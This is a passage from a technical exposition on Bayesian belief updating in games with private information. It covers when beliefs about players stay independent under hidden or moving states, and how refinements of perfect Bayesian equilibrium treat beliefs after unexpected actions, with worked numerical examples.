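The earlier proof needs only one more step, which is to multiply the joint belief after the actions by Q_1 × ... × Q_n and sum over all the old values. The result is again a product of sums.

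Vasal and colleagues also prove that the players' sequences of past and present types are independent of one another given the public actions. A player therefore learns nothing about the others from remembering its own earlier types. If players' actions depend on remembered types, the filter has to track those types as well as current ones, but it can still track each player separately.

Mahajan (2011), in *Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing*, analyses an example with binary private variables, in which two transmitters share a radio channel and each can store one message. Each transmitter privately knows whether it has a message waiting, but both observe who sends. If only one sends, its message gets through and leaves the store. If both send, the messages collide and remain stored. A new message that arrives at a full store is lost. The transmitters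 cooperate to get as many messages through as possible, but the filter would be the same for rivals with the same strategies.

Suppose each transmitter starts with a message with probability 0.5, sends a waiting message with probability 0.5, and receives a new one with probability 0.2 at the end of each round. In round 1 only transmitter 1 sends. Its message is now gone, so it has one waiting only if a new one arrived, which has probability 0.2. Transmitter 2's silence lowers the probability that it had a message to 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333. Because a new message may then have arrived, the probability that it has one waiting after the round is 0.333 + 0.667 × 0.2 = 0.467. In round 2 both are silent.

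| Probability of a waiting message | Transmitter 1 | Transmitter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Round 1, given the actions | 1 | 0.333 |
| Round 1, after deliveries and arrivals | 0.2 | 0.467 |
| Round 2, given the actions | 0.111 | 0.304 |
| Round 2, after deliveries and arrivals | 0.289 | 0.443 |

At the end, both have a message waiting with probability 0.289 × 0.443 = 0.128.

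The order of the steps matters. An observer who accounted for the arrival before the silence would give transmitter 2 a probability of 0.429 after round 1 instead of 0.467, because they would be treating the silence as evidence about a message that arrived only afterwards.

One player's action can now change the belief about another player. If transmitter 2 had also sent in round 1, the collision would have left transmitter 1's message in place, and the probability that transmitter 1 had a message waiting would be 1 instead of 0.2. Transmitter 2's action affects what happens to the message after transmitter 1 chooses, but gives no evidence about what transmitter 1 had when it chose.

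A changing state causes no difficulty if everyone sees it. In the 2015 model of Ouyang and colleagues, both the private variables and a public state change over time, and the public state depends on the actions and its own random noise. Its past values are part of the public history, so the observer needs only one belief per player.

### When the variables start out dependent

Vasal (2018), in *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states*, drops the assumption that the private variables start out independent. They can be related in any way, but they never change. The observer keeps one joint belief about them, and each player conditions that belief on its own type to get beliefs about the others' types.

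Watching the actions does not turn such a belief into a product. For two binary variables, a convenient measure of dependence is the odds ratio,

P(1, 1) P(0, 0) / [P(1, 0) P(0, 1)],

which equals 1 when the variables are independent. A product-form likelihood multiplies the top and the bottom by the same amount, so it leaves the ratio unchanged. With the project's quality unknown, the odds ratio for two investors' signals is 4.52 before investor 1 acts and still 4.52 after she invests.

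Movement weakens the dependence between the variables. If each variable moves by its own rule, each move multiplies the covariance by λ_1λ_2, where λ_i = Q_i(1 | 1, a) − Q_i(1 | 0, a) measures how much variable i's current value affects its next one. If λ_1 and λ_2 are both 0.8, five moves with no informative actions in between reduce the covariance to about 11% of its original size.

### Players who are unsure of their own type

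In *Decentralized Bayesian learning in dynamic games*, Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016) extend the filter to players who see their own types only with noise. For example, a worker may be unsure of his own ability and learn about it from how his tasks go. The types again change independently, and each player's observations depend only on that player's own type and the public actions.

Let ξ_i now stand for player i's belief about its own type. The player updates ξ_i from its own observations and the public actions, without needing to know the other players' strategies, because the others have no private information about θ_i. With a hidden common state, by contrast, players learn from one another's actions and need to know one another's strategies to do so.

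The observer keeps a probability for each possible value of ξ_i and runs the same filter with ξ_i in place of θ_i. Suppose a player's type is good or bad with equal probability, and a first observation is right with probability 0.8, so ξ_i is 0.8 or 0.2. The player invests with probability 0.9 if ξ_i is 0.8 and with probability 0.3 if ξ_i is 0.2. After the player invests, the observer assigns probability 0.75 to ξ_i being 0.8.

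Now the type changes with probability 0.1, and the player then makes another observation, which is again right with probability 0.8. A belief of 0.8 first moves to 0.74 and then to 0.919 or 0.416, depending on the observation. A belief of 0.2 moves to 0.26 and then to 0.584 or 0.081. The observer cannot see which observation the player made, so all four values remain possible, with probabilities 0.483, 0.267, 0.089 and 0.161 respectively. The number of possible values can double every round, but the beliefs about different players remain separate.

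Mahajan proves a similar result for players who also see a shared state that changes over time. Given the public history, the hidden types are independent across players, and so are the players' beliefs about their own types.

### A hidden state that moves

Suppose each day's state is a fair coin toss, independent of earlier tosses. Each of two players has a private variable that matches yesterday's toss with probability 0.9, and the two variables are independent given that toss. They agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Today's toss is unrelated to both variables, so they still agree with probability 0.82 given today's state. If they were independent given today's state, they would agree with probability 0.5.

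Private variables that depend on earlier states can remain dependent given the current state, because an observer who conditions only on today's state still has to average over yesterday's. The dependence is weaker when the state changes slowly, because today's state is then a good guide to yesterday's. If the coin keeps its value from one day to the next with probability 0.9, the variables still agree with probability 0.82, but they would now agree with probability 0.705 if they were independent given today's state. If the state never changes, the two probabilities are equal.

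Conditional on the whole path of states, the joint belief about the private variables is again a product of separate beliefs about each player. Mahajan proves this for a shared state that everyone sees. He writes the probability of a history as a product of one factor per player, covering that player's actions and private changes, and one factor for the changes in the shared state. The last factor does not involve the private variables, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The same algebra works for a hidden state if the observer does it separately for each path the state might have taken.

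Let G(s' | s, a) be the probability that the state moves from s to s'. The observer runs the belief filter along every path and revises the probability of each path:

new P(path, s') = P(path) × L_1(path) × ... × L_n(path) × G(s' | s, a) / (the sum of the same expression over all paths and all s').

Here s is the latest state on the path, and L_i(path) is the probability of player i's action for someone who knows the path.

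The difficulty is that k possible states give k^t paths after t rounds. Two states give 1,024 paths after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. Eventually the separate beliefs require more numbers than the joint belief they were supposed to simplify. For example, if there are two states and ten players with binary private variables, and players act only on their current variables, a joint table for the current state and all ten variables has 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 entries, however long the game lasts. Separate beliefs need ten numbers and a weight for each path, which comes to 2^8 × 11 = 2,816 numbers by round eight.

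Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2013), in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, address the same difficulty for hidden processes in general. They divide the hidden variables into two groups so that beliefs about the second are easy to calculate exactly once the whole path of the first is known. They then sample a limited number of paths for the first group and calculate those beliefs along each. They copy paths that make the observations likely, and paths that make them unlikely tend to drop out. In a game, this means sampling paths of the state, keeping exact per-player beliefs for each, and multiplying each path's weight by L_1(path) × ... × L_n(path) in every round. Doucet and colleagues prove that, for a given number of samples, the weights vary no more than they would if one sampled all the hidden variables.

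In several situations the observer does not need every path:

- The private variables are drawn afresh each round from the current state. They are then independent given that state alone. In the coin example they are drawn afresh from yesterday's state, so it is enough to keep the last two states.
- The state becomes public after a delay of d rounds. Only the paths since the last known state matter, and there are at most k^d of them.
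- The state moves without randomness. Each starting state then leads to a single path once the actions are known, so there are never more than k paths.
- The state can change only once. If a project can turn from good to bad but never back, there are t + 1 paths after t rounds, not 2^t.

The exception for fresh draws may not apply when the state is hidden and tends to persist. A player can then still learn about today's state from yesterday's signal, and so has a reason to act on it. The player's private variable is therefore the whole list of signals it has received, and different players' lists are not generally independent given today's state.

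### Changes that depend on several hidden variables

In all these cases, no player's hidden variable affects the state or another player's variable. Suppose instead that two fishing fleets each know whether their own nets are fine or coarse. Fine nets catch young fish, so next season's stock is healthy with probability 0.9 if both fleets use coarse nets, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if neither does. Each fleet initially has fine nets with probability 0.5, independently of the other.

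If the stock turns out to be depleted, each fleet has fine nets with probability 0.7, and both have them with probability 0.45, where independence would give 0.49. If fleet 1 is then found to have coarse nets, the probability that fleet 2 has fine nets rises from 0.7 to 0.833. The sign rule applies with the probability of the new state as the likelihood, so conditioning on the state creates the dependence here. In terms of Mahajan's proof, the factor for the state now contains the private variables and no longer cancels.

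If the observer left the stock out, the nets would remain independent, because averaging over healthy and depleted stocks removes the evidence. But if each fleet later takes a private reading of the stock, the readings are dependent unless the observer conditions on the stock.

Suppose each fleet independently damages the stock with a probability that depends on its own nets, and the stock stays healthy only when neither fleet damages it. Then, as with the partners' joint project, a healthy season leaves the beliefs about the two fleets' nets separate, but a depleted stock generally makes them dependent.

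Private variables can also affect one another directly. Suppose two workshops each have a good or a bad production method, independently and with equal probability. In each round, workshop 2 secretly copies workshop 1's method with probability 0.2 and otherwise keeps its own. After one round, both have good methods with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, rather than the 0.25 implied by independence, although nobody has observed anything. If workshop 3 copies workshop 2 in the same way, its method is still independent of workshop 1's after one round, but not after two. The covariance between workshops 1 and 3 is then 0.01, compared with 0.05 between workshops 1 and 2 after the first round.

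Dependence of this kind spreads quickly. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, describe a process whose variables all start out independent and have few links between them. By the third time step, no two are independent, even given any of the others. If one also observes a variable that depends on the process, this happens by the second step. They conclude that the belief soon becomes fully correlated unless the process splits into completely independent parts.

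Hidden shocks that hit several players have a similar effect. Suppose two firms have low costs, and with probability 0.5 the price of a material rises without the public noticing. If it does, each firm's costs become high with probability 0.8, independently. Both firms then have high costs with probability 0.32, but if their costs were independent, the probability would be 0.16. Including the shock in the state restores independence, as it did with the analyst's report that all three investors had read, but an observer who does this every round must again keep track of paths.

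### A test for any transition rule

To test a rule, write down the probability of the next state and the next private variables, given the current ones and the public actions. If the private variables are independent at the start, they remain independent given the path of states whenever this probability has the form

G(s, s', a) × R_1(θ_1, θ_1', s, s', a) × ... × R_n(θ_n, θ_n', s, s', a).

G and the R_i can be any non-negative functions, not necessarily probabilities. In practice, three questions usually settle the matter:

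1. Does a player's next private variable depend on another player's hidden variable, or on noise that they share? If it depends on the other player's variable, expect the beliefs to become coupled. If the noise is shared, add it to the state and ask again.
2. Does the next state depend on hidden private variables? If so, the beliefs stay separate only when its probability splits into one factor per player.
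3. If the rule passes both tests, what does the observer know about the state? One belief per player is enough if the state is public. A fixed hidden state requires one for each of its values, and a moving hidden state generally requires one for each path.

Mahajan's example of a mobile phone network shows why the second question needs care. The phone's position is its private variable, hidden from the network. The phone and the network share a record of where the network last located the phone, and this record depends on the phone's position. But the network has no private variable, so the phone's factor can account for the position's whole effect on the record, and the rule passes.

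When players draw cards from a shared deck, the probability of player 1's next hand depends on both players' current hands, because player 1 cannot draw a card that player 2 is holding.

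## What should players believe about one another after an action nobody expected?

Every update so far has divided by the probability of what the players did. Suppose investor 1's strategy is to invest regardless of her signal, but she stays out. That action had probability zero in both states, so L_1(s) is zero and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. The rule then places no restriction on what the others believe about her signal or investor 2's, even if everyone knows the state and investor 2 has not moved. The theorem covers only actions with positive probability, so independence after a surprise requires a further assumption.

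These beliefs matter even if no surprise happens, because players decide whether to deviate from their strategies by working out how the others would react. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players act optimally given their beliefs after every history, including off-path histories, which have probability zero under the equilibrium strategies. The Ohio State lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* use Spence's model of education to show how much depends on these off-path beliefs. In a simple numerical version, a worker's productivity is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the employer pays what it expects the productivity to be. Education does not raise productivity, and a level e of education costs the worker e divided by their productivity.

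Suppose both types of worker choose the same level of education e*, so the wage is 1.5. If the employer takes any other level as proof of low productivity, a worker who deviates gets at most 1. A low-productivity worker gets 1.5 − e* by choosing e*, so any e* up to 0.5 is an equilibrium. If the employer ignored surprises and kept paying 1.5, workers would skip education, and only e* = 0 would remain of these equilibria.

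In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2026) points out that economists use the concept widely but have no universally accepted definition of it. The definitions differ in what they add to Bayes' rule. Two common additions are that players update in the same way and that they treat their opponents as independent.

### Conditions that keep the players separate

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, gave a definition for games in which the private variables start out independent and everyone sees every action. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, restates its conditions on beliefs:

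1. The belief about player i after a round depends only on the public history before that round and on player i's own action in it.
2. This belief follows Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.
3. Beliefs about different players are independent.

Game theorists call the idea behind the first condition "no signaling what you don't know". Player 2 has no information about player 1's private variable, so even an unexpected action by player 2 is not evidence about it. The second condition still applies after an unexpected action. According to the Ohio State notes, the other players form a new belief about the player who deviated and update it by Bayes' rule, forming another if that player contradicts its strategy again.

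Suppose two investors are considering unrelated projects, and each has a high signal with probability 0.5. They decide at the same time. Investor 1 is expected to invest whatever her signal is, but she stays out. Investor 2 invests, which he does with probability 0.9 after a high signal and 0.3 after a low one. Bayes' rule can't be applied to this pair of actions because the pair had probability zero. Under Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions, the belief that investor 2's signal is high still rises to 0.75, just as it would if investor 1 had invested, and only the belief about investor 1 remains open.

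The public belief also requires the players to agree. In an example from Battigalli's slides, players 2 and 3 both see player 1 make an unexpected move. Bayes' rule allows them to draw different conclusions about player 1, even though they started with the same beliefs and saw the same thing, unless common beliefs are also required. It also allows player 3 to change its mind about player 1 after an unexpected move by player 2, unless updating must be independent. Without the requirement of common beliefs, an analyst would need a separate belief about player 1 for each of the other players.

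Common beliefs are harder to defend than independent updating. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, reports the objection that players have no reason to share a theory about something that was not supposed to happen. The usual reply is that equilibrium analysis already assumes players agree about one another's strategies, and that agreement about deviations is a similar assumption.

### Choosing a belief about the player who deviated

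Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions do not determine the new belief about the deviating player. The rule of Vasal and colleagues, mentioned earlier, keeps the old belief and adjusts it only for possible changes in the private variable. If the other players believe that a player's costs are low with probability 0.8, and costs switch between low and high with probability 0.1 each round, then after a surprise they believe the costs are low with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The rule is convenient in an algorithm because it gives an answer after every history and needs no information beyond the old belief.

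The rule can also lead players to an odd explanation. Consider a game in which low-cost players should pay for a public benefit, high-cost players should refuse, and costs never change. A player refuses in round 1, so everyone concludes that its cost is high. In round 2 it pays. Either a high-cost player paid by mistake in round 2, or a low-cost player refused by mistake in round 1. The rule keeps the probability of a high cost at 1, so the other players accept the first explanation, even though only a low-cost player was supposed to pay.

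The second explanation also satisfies Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions, since the belief about a player still depends only on that player's own actions, but it changes the incentives. Under the first explanation, a player who refuses once keeps a reputation for high costs even if it later pays, whereas under the second, it loses that reputation by paying once. Different explanations can therefore support different equilibria, just as the employer's different interpretations of unexpected education levels did.

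### Independent mistakes

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) avoids zero probabilities by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes, or "tremble". As Manea explains, the analyst looks for strategies that give every action a positive probability and approach the equilibrium strategies as mistakes become rarer. Bayes' rule then gives beliefs at every step, and the players' equilibrium beliefs are the limit of those beliefs. Mistakes at different decision points are independent.

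Suppose player i takes the unexpected action with probability ε × t(θ_i), where ε is small and t can differ between values of the private variable. The factor ε cancels in Bayes' rule, so the new belief is proportional to b_i(θ_i) × t(θ_i). It depends on which values of θ_i make this mistake more likely, but not on how rare mistakes are. By choosing t, the analyst can justify any belief about player i that gives weight only to values that had positive probability beforehand. For every positive ε, all actions are possible, so the theorem applies and the joint belief is a product with one factor per player. The limit as ε goes to zero is also a product, and player i's mistake does not change the factors for the other players.

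It can be hard to find a suitable sequence of mistakes, or to prove that none exists. In *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria*, Battigalli (1996) makes the more basic objection that sequential equilibrium uses mistakes to define beliefs, even though players ignore the possibility of future mistakes when they choose what to do. He therefore looks for a justification that does not involve mistakes.

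His alternative starts from a conditional probability system, which gives probabilities conditional on every event, including events of probability zero. These probabilities must satisfy the chain rule, so if A lies inside B and B inside C, then P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C). Strategic independence then requires that information only about one player's strategy not change beliefs only about another's, even when the information is a surprise.

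Strategic independence is slightly weaker than independent mistakes. In an example that Kohlberg and Reny found and Battigalli analyses, players 1 and 2 each have one expected action and two possible mistakes, x_1 and x_2 for player 1 and y_1 and y_2 for player 2. Player 3 considers x_1 alone infinitely more likely than y_1 alone, and y_2 alone infinitely more likely than x_2 alone. If mistakes were independent, their probabilities would multiply, so x_1 and y_2 together would have to be infinitely more likely than x_2 and y_1 together. Strategic independence allows the opposite ranking of the pairs, because it only requires player 3 to rank each player's actions in the same way whatever the other does.

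Kohlberg and Reny also showed that independent mistakes correspond to beliefs that an outside observer could extend to any number of identical copies of the game, treating the copies as symmetric and independent of one another.

The difference matters only if a player might not be able to tell who deviated. Battigalli proves that the two requirements are equivalent when every player who moves can identify the deviators, as they can in games where everyone sees every action.

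When actions are hidden, even independent mistakes can leave beliefs about different players correlated. Suppose two players are both supposed to invest, and a third learns only that at least one of them stayed out. If the two make mistakes independently and with equal probability, then as that probability approaches zero, the third player becomes certain that exactly one stayed out and assigns probability 1/2 to each. The probability that both stayed out is then 0, whereas it would be 1/4 if the beliefs were independent.

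No pair of independent strategies produces these beliefs through Bayes' rule, because if the players act independently and each might stay out, then both might stay out. Kreps and Ramey concluded that such beliefs violate independence between opponents. Battigalli disagrees, and the earlier examples of totals support him, because learning a report of this kind makes independent actions correlated in a player's beliefs even when the report is unsurprising.

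Fudenberg and Tirole also extended "no signaling what you don't know" to general games, where it is weaker than strategic independence. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, give an example with three firms. Firms A and B decide at the same time whether to invest, and B can choose a small or a large investment. Both should stay out. Firm C sees whether each firm invested, but not how much B invested. If B invests, the extended condition lets C believe that B's investment is large if A also invested and small if A did not, even though B could not see A's choice.

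A similar example from Battigalli shows that this freedom depends on how the analyst draws the game. The condition prevents an action from being evidence about earlier moves that the player taking it could not see, but it restricts inferences about later moves less. C's belief about the size of B's investment can therefore depend on A's action if the diagram puts A's move first, but not if it puts B's move first. A and B move simultaneously, so both diagrams describe the same game, and this dependence is a weakness of the condition. Strategic independence has the same implications for both diagrams.

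### Updating one part when another has met a surprise

Watson proposes a condition called plain consistency. To check it, analysts compare only a player's belief at one decision point with the same player's belief at the next. They don't need to find a sequence of mistakes or a full conditional probability system.

Suppose a player considers two quantities, X and Y, independent. The player then learns that X lies in a set E, which had positive probability, and that Y lies in a set F, which had probability zero. Bayes' rule gives no joint belief, but P(X | E) is still well defined. Plain consistency requires the player to use it for X and to keep X and Y independent, whatever the player now believes about Y.

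In Watson's example, player 2 chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 learns that player 2 did not choose the first action and that player 1 did something that had probability zero. Player 3 must then assign player 2's remaining actions probabilities of 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 and 0.6 / 0.8 = 3/4. Several other definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium would allow player 3 to assign them any probabilities, because the combined event had probability zero.

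The information must consist of one statement about X and another about Y, the same form that kept private variables independent after expected observations. It always has this form in games with independent private variables and public actions, if X is everything about one player and Y is everything about the others. For players who behaved as expected, plain consistency then gives the same update as Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions.

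Watson proves that, for finite games, independent mistakes imply strategic independence, which implies plain consistency. Plain consistency is weaker partly because it allows two players to interpret the same surprise differently, and allows one player to use different explanations depending on how the game reached that point. Plain consistency also applies to games with infinitely many actions, where the usual definition of sequential equilibrium does not.

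### When deviations may have a common cause

Merotto and Wolitzky argue that independence can be too strong an assumption. In their example, three firms, A, B and C, each choose whether to invest. A firm that stays out earns 0, and one that invests earns the number of firms that invest, minus 3/2. Firms A and B, which form an upstream market, choose simultaneously. C sees only B's choice before making its own.

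In equilibrium all three invest, and each earns 3/2. Now suppose C sees B stay out. If A invested, C would earn 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 by investing. If A also stayed out, C would lose 1/2. Let q be the probability that C gives to A having invested. C's expected profit from investing is

q × 1/2 − (1 − q) × 1/2 = q − 1/2,

so C invests if q is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below.

If mistakes are independent, q is 1. For example, if A and B each stayed out by mistake with probability 0.01, then after B's deviation C would assign probability 0.99 to A having invested. This probability approaches 1 as mistakes become rarer. Strategic independence, plain consistency and "no signaling what you don't know" also require q = 1, because B did not know A's choice.

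But C may suspect that something unexpected has hit the whole upstream market. Let δ be the probability of a shock that keeps both A and B out, and ε the probability that B alone stays out. Given that B stayed out, q is ε / (ε + δ). If δ is 0.002 and ε is 0.001, q is 1/3, and C stays out. Dividing both probabilities by a million would not change q. C stays out as long as it thinks a shock is more likely than an isolated mistake by B.

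Merotto and Wolitzky's conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows such beliefs. It requires all players' beliefs to come from one conditional probability system on the outcomes of the game. Players must apply Bayes' rule after every event of positive probability, including those that follow a deviation. After an event of probability zero, they may form any common belief. To check the requirement, the analyst can give each point in the game a rank and a positive probability. The rank measures how strongly players disbelieve that play will reach that point. When players learn that play has reached one of several points, they consider only those with the lowest rank and weight them in proportion to their probabilities.

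In the three-firm game, the point where A invested and B stayed out can have the same rank as the point where A did not invest and B stayed out. C's belief q that A invested can then be any number strictly between 0 and 1. If the first point has the lower rank, q is 1, and if it has the higher rank, q is 0.

The table lists the main requirements from strongest to weakest, following Merotto and Wolitzky. Mailath's almost perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires Bayes' rule between earlier and later decision points, but it does not restrict how beliefs at two points relate when neither follows the other.

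| Requirement on beliefs | Firm C's belief that A invested |
|---|---|
| Independent mistakes (sequential equilibrium) | 1 |
| Strategic independence | 1 |
| No signaling what you don't know | 1 |
| One conditional probability system on outcomes | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Almost perfect Bayesian equilibrium | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path only | anything from 0 to 1 |

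Plain consistency requires more independence but less agreement between players than Merotto and Wolitzky's condition does. Neither condition therefore implies the other, so plain consistency does not fit into this list.

In this game, the dispute affects only what C would do after a deviation, since B would lose by staying out whatever C did. The dispute would also affect the equilibrium if B received 2 whenever both B and C stayed out, because B would deviate if it expected C to stay out too. All three firms could then invest in equilibrium only if q were at least 1/2.

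The case for independence is that each player acts alone and can respond only to what it knows. If A and B cannot communicate and have no common information, B's action cannot depend on A's. But a surprise is evidence that C's model of the game may be wrong. A and B may have talked to each other or responded to the same news, and the model includes neither possibility. Battigalli himself treats independence as a benchmark, not a universal rule, and finds Kreps and Ramey's case for expecting correlated moves after a deviation quite convincing.

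Merotto and Wolitzky's players may think that such a shock affected earlier moves, but they always expect their opponents to return to the equilibrium strategies afterwards. A shock to the upstream market might well last longer. Merotto and Wolitzky note that an earlier concept lets shocks affect future play too, but it is too permissive to guarantee equilibrium play in the parts of the game that form games of their own.

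An analyst who has a particular shock in mind can include it in the common state S with a small probability. B's deviation then makes the shock more likely, which makes it more likely that A stayed out, and the beliefs about A and B remain separate given S. This requires a view on how likely the shock is compared with an isolated mistake, which C needs anyway to choose q. Correlated deviations are harder to avoid when nobody can say what the common cause might be. If a game with private variables allows them, one player's unexpected action can change the belief about another's private variable even when the state is known, so beliefs about the players can no longer be updated separately.

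### A surprise when the state is hidden

Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions above apply to private variables that start out independent. With a hidden common state, an unexpected action by player 1 should usually change the belief about player 2, because the action may be evidence about the state. The natural restriction is that player 1's action does not change the belief about player 2 conditional on the state.

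This restriction follows if players make mistakes independently. If player 1 takes the unexpected action with probability ε × t(θ_1), the earlier two-layer update applies for any positive ε. The factor ε again cancels, leaving the same formulas with t(θ_1) in place of player 1's strategy. The surprise therefore changes beliefs about player 1 and the state, but not beliefs about the other players given the state.

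In the earlier example of three investors with a shared project, investor 1 might stay out when no one has acted yet, even though she should have invested after either signal. The consequences depend on t, which describes how the others explain her action.

| Explanation of investor 1's action | Her signal is high | The project is good | Investor 2's signal is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a low signal could cause it | 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
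| Three times as likely after a low signal | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Equally likely after either signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only a high signal could cause it | 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

In every row, investor 2's signal is still high with probability 0.8 if the project is good and 0.2 if it is bad.

The restriction also limits what a surprise can reveal about the state. If q(θ_1) is the belief about investor 1's signal after the surprise, then

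new P(s) = Σ q(θ_1) × P(s | θ_1, h).

The new belief about the state is an average of the beliefs an observer would hold after learning each possible signal. Here those beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, so her action cannot move the probability of a good project outside this range. An insider who knew the project's quality could move it anywhere between 0 and 1, and someone with no information could not move it at all. Watson proves a general version for games in which one player acts on private information about nature's choices and the others then observe something that depends on that action. His result follows from plain consistency and allows correlated types.

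One of his examples shows what can happen without this limit. A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 does not see it but chooses a test, and player 2 sees the test and its result before acting. Player 2 gets 0 from action 0, while action 1 gives 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. Player 1 always wants player 2 to take action 1. The best test for player 1 reports 1 whenever the state is 1, and half the time when it is 0. After a report of 1, the probability of state 1 is 2/3, which is just high enough for player 2 to be willing to take action 1. Player 2 then takes action 1 with probability 0.75 overall, compared with 0.5 under a test that reveals the state.

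If Bayes' rule applies only on the equilibrium path, player 1 may still choose the revealing test. Player 2 could treat any other test as proof that the state is 0, whatever the result, so player 1 would gain nothing by switching. But player 1 knows nothing about the state, so the choice of test can't be evidence about it. Economists often don't state the assumption that rules out such beliefs. Watson examined ten articles on games of this broad kind, published in leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023, and found that seven do not analyse a fully specified game and one more does not formally define its equilibrium concept.

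When the state is hidden, agreement between players also needs a more careful definition. Suppose everyone thinks that investor 1 was three times as likely to stay out after a low signal as after a high one. If investor 3 has a high signal, he now believes that her signal is high with probability 0.415 and that the project is good with probability 0.683. If his signal is low, these probabilities are 0.136 and 0.119. Both types of investor 3 explain her action in the same way, but they disagree about her signal because they started with different beliefs about the project. The definition should therefore require players to share the explanation t, or the same beliefs given the state, but not the same final belief about her signal.

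Plain consistency does not require even this, since it lets a player's explanation of a surprise depend on that player's private variable. Suppose investor 3 ignores the surprise if his signal is high but, if his signal is low, takes it as proof that hers is low too. Given a good project, he believes that her signal is high with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. His signal affects his belief about hers even when the state is fixed, so he can no longer get his private belief by combining his signal with the public belief.

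A later surprise may also bring back a state that the players had ruled out. Suppose investor 1 is an insider who should invest exactly when the project is good. She stays out, so everyone concludes that it is bad. Investor 2 then invests, using the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. In the next round, investor 1 invests after all, and the others start to wonder whether her first decision was the mistake. They now need a belief about investor 2's signal given a good project, which should be 0.923, the value that follows from his decision to invest. An observer must therefore keep updating the beliefs about each player even for states that currently have probability zero.

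## What can be done when the private variables are dependent, and what does ignoring it cost?

Suppose again that investors 1 and 2 use the original investment probabilities, that everyone knows the project is good, and that a newspaper reports only that exactly one of them has invested. An observer who keeps two separate beliefs will put the probability that both signals are high at 0.414, when the correct value is 0.336. A full table of joint probabilities would give the correct value, but it doubles in size with every extra investor, so a smaller representation would be useful.

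### Adding the source of the dependence to the state

The newspaper did not say who invested. The observer can add this to the state, which then has two equally likely values, "only investor 1" and "only investor 2". Given either value, the two signals are independent. If only investor 1 invested, her signal is high with probability 0.923 and investor 2's is high with probability 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.22 = 0.364. If only investor 2 invested, the two probabilities swap. In either case, both signals are high with probability 0.923 × 0.364 = 0.336, which is the correct value. From then on, the observer keeps per-player beliefs for each value of the larger state and updates them in two layers as before.

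The same method works for a coin that only the players see, or for an unknown convention that they share. But the state can grow quickly. If the newspaper reported that five of ten investors had invested, the observer would need a value of the state for each of the 252 possible groups of five, and further reports of this kind would multiply that number.

The observer can always make the private variables conditionally independent by using all but one of them as the state, since only one is then still unknown. But with ten players who each have one binary variable, this state has 2^9 = 512 possible values, so it is useful to find the smallest state that works.

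Gossner and colleagues prove that any state that makes the types independent must reveal everything that is common knowledge among the players. Suppose two combinations of types are both possible under the same value of the state. Because the types are independent given the state, every mixture of the two is also possible, so one can get from the first to the second by changing one player's type at a time. The two combinations therefore belong to the same group in Aumann's construction. The state thus needs at least as many values as there are groups, but this lower limit is often too low to help. For example, the three investors' signals form a single group, but a state with only one value would not make them independent.

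For two players, the smallest number of state values that can make their private variables conditionally independent is exactly the nonnegative rank of their joint probability table. The table has player 1's values as rows and player 2's as columns. Its nonnegative rank is the smallest k for which it is a sum of k tables with no negative entries, each a function of the row times a function of the column. This rank is at least the ordinary rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, and at most the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The two ranks are equal if the ordinary rank is 1 or 2.

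In the example from Gossner and colleagues, two players receive numbers from 1 to 3, and the pair (1, 1) never occurs. The second and third rows are identical, so the rank is 2. The two states found earlier, whether the first number is 1 and whether the second number is 1, are therefore both as small as possible, and an analyst can choose the more convenient one.

The ordinary rank of the probability table can understate how many values the common state needs. Suppose player 1 learns one corner of a square and player 2 learns one of the two sides that meet there, with all eight pairs equally likely. The table has rank 3, because the rows for two opposite corners have the same sum as the rows for the other two. But the variables must be independent given the state, so for each value of the state, every possible corner must touch every possible side. At most two pairs can satisfy this together,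 so the state needs four values to cover all eight. Using player 1's own variable as the state also takes four values, so no smaller state is available.

With more players, the state may need a very large number of values. Suppose a report reveals that an even number of ten investors have high signals. Each value of the state must then determine every investor's signal, because changing any one signal would make the number odd. The state therefore needs a separate value for each of the 512 possible combinations, which is the most that ten binary variables can require.

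### Keeping the dependence as a fixed factor

Cards are another case in which a larger state saves nothing. Suppose two players each receive one card from a deck of a king, a queen and a jack, the third card stays face down, and all six deals are equally likely. The joint probability table for the players' cards has zeros on its diagonal and rank 3, so the state needs three values to make the cards conditionally independent, as many as there are cards a player could hold. The face-down card cannot serve as that state because, once it is known, each player's card determines the other's. If it is the king, for example, one player has the queen and the other has the jack.

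However, all of this dependence comes from the deal and none from the players' actions. An observer can therefore leave the probabilities of the deal alone and keep one list of weights for each player:

P(θ_1, ..., θ_n | h) is proportional to P_0(θ_1, ..., θ_n) × w_1(θ_1) × ... × w_n(θ_n).

P_0 is the starting probability of the combination, and every weight starts at 1. When player i acts, the observer multiplies w_i(θ_i) by σ_i(a_i | θ_i, h) and leaves the other weights unchanged. This is Bayes' rule with the normalizing division left until later, and it is exact whenever the likelihood of the actions is a product of one factor per player, each depending only on that player's private variable.

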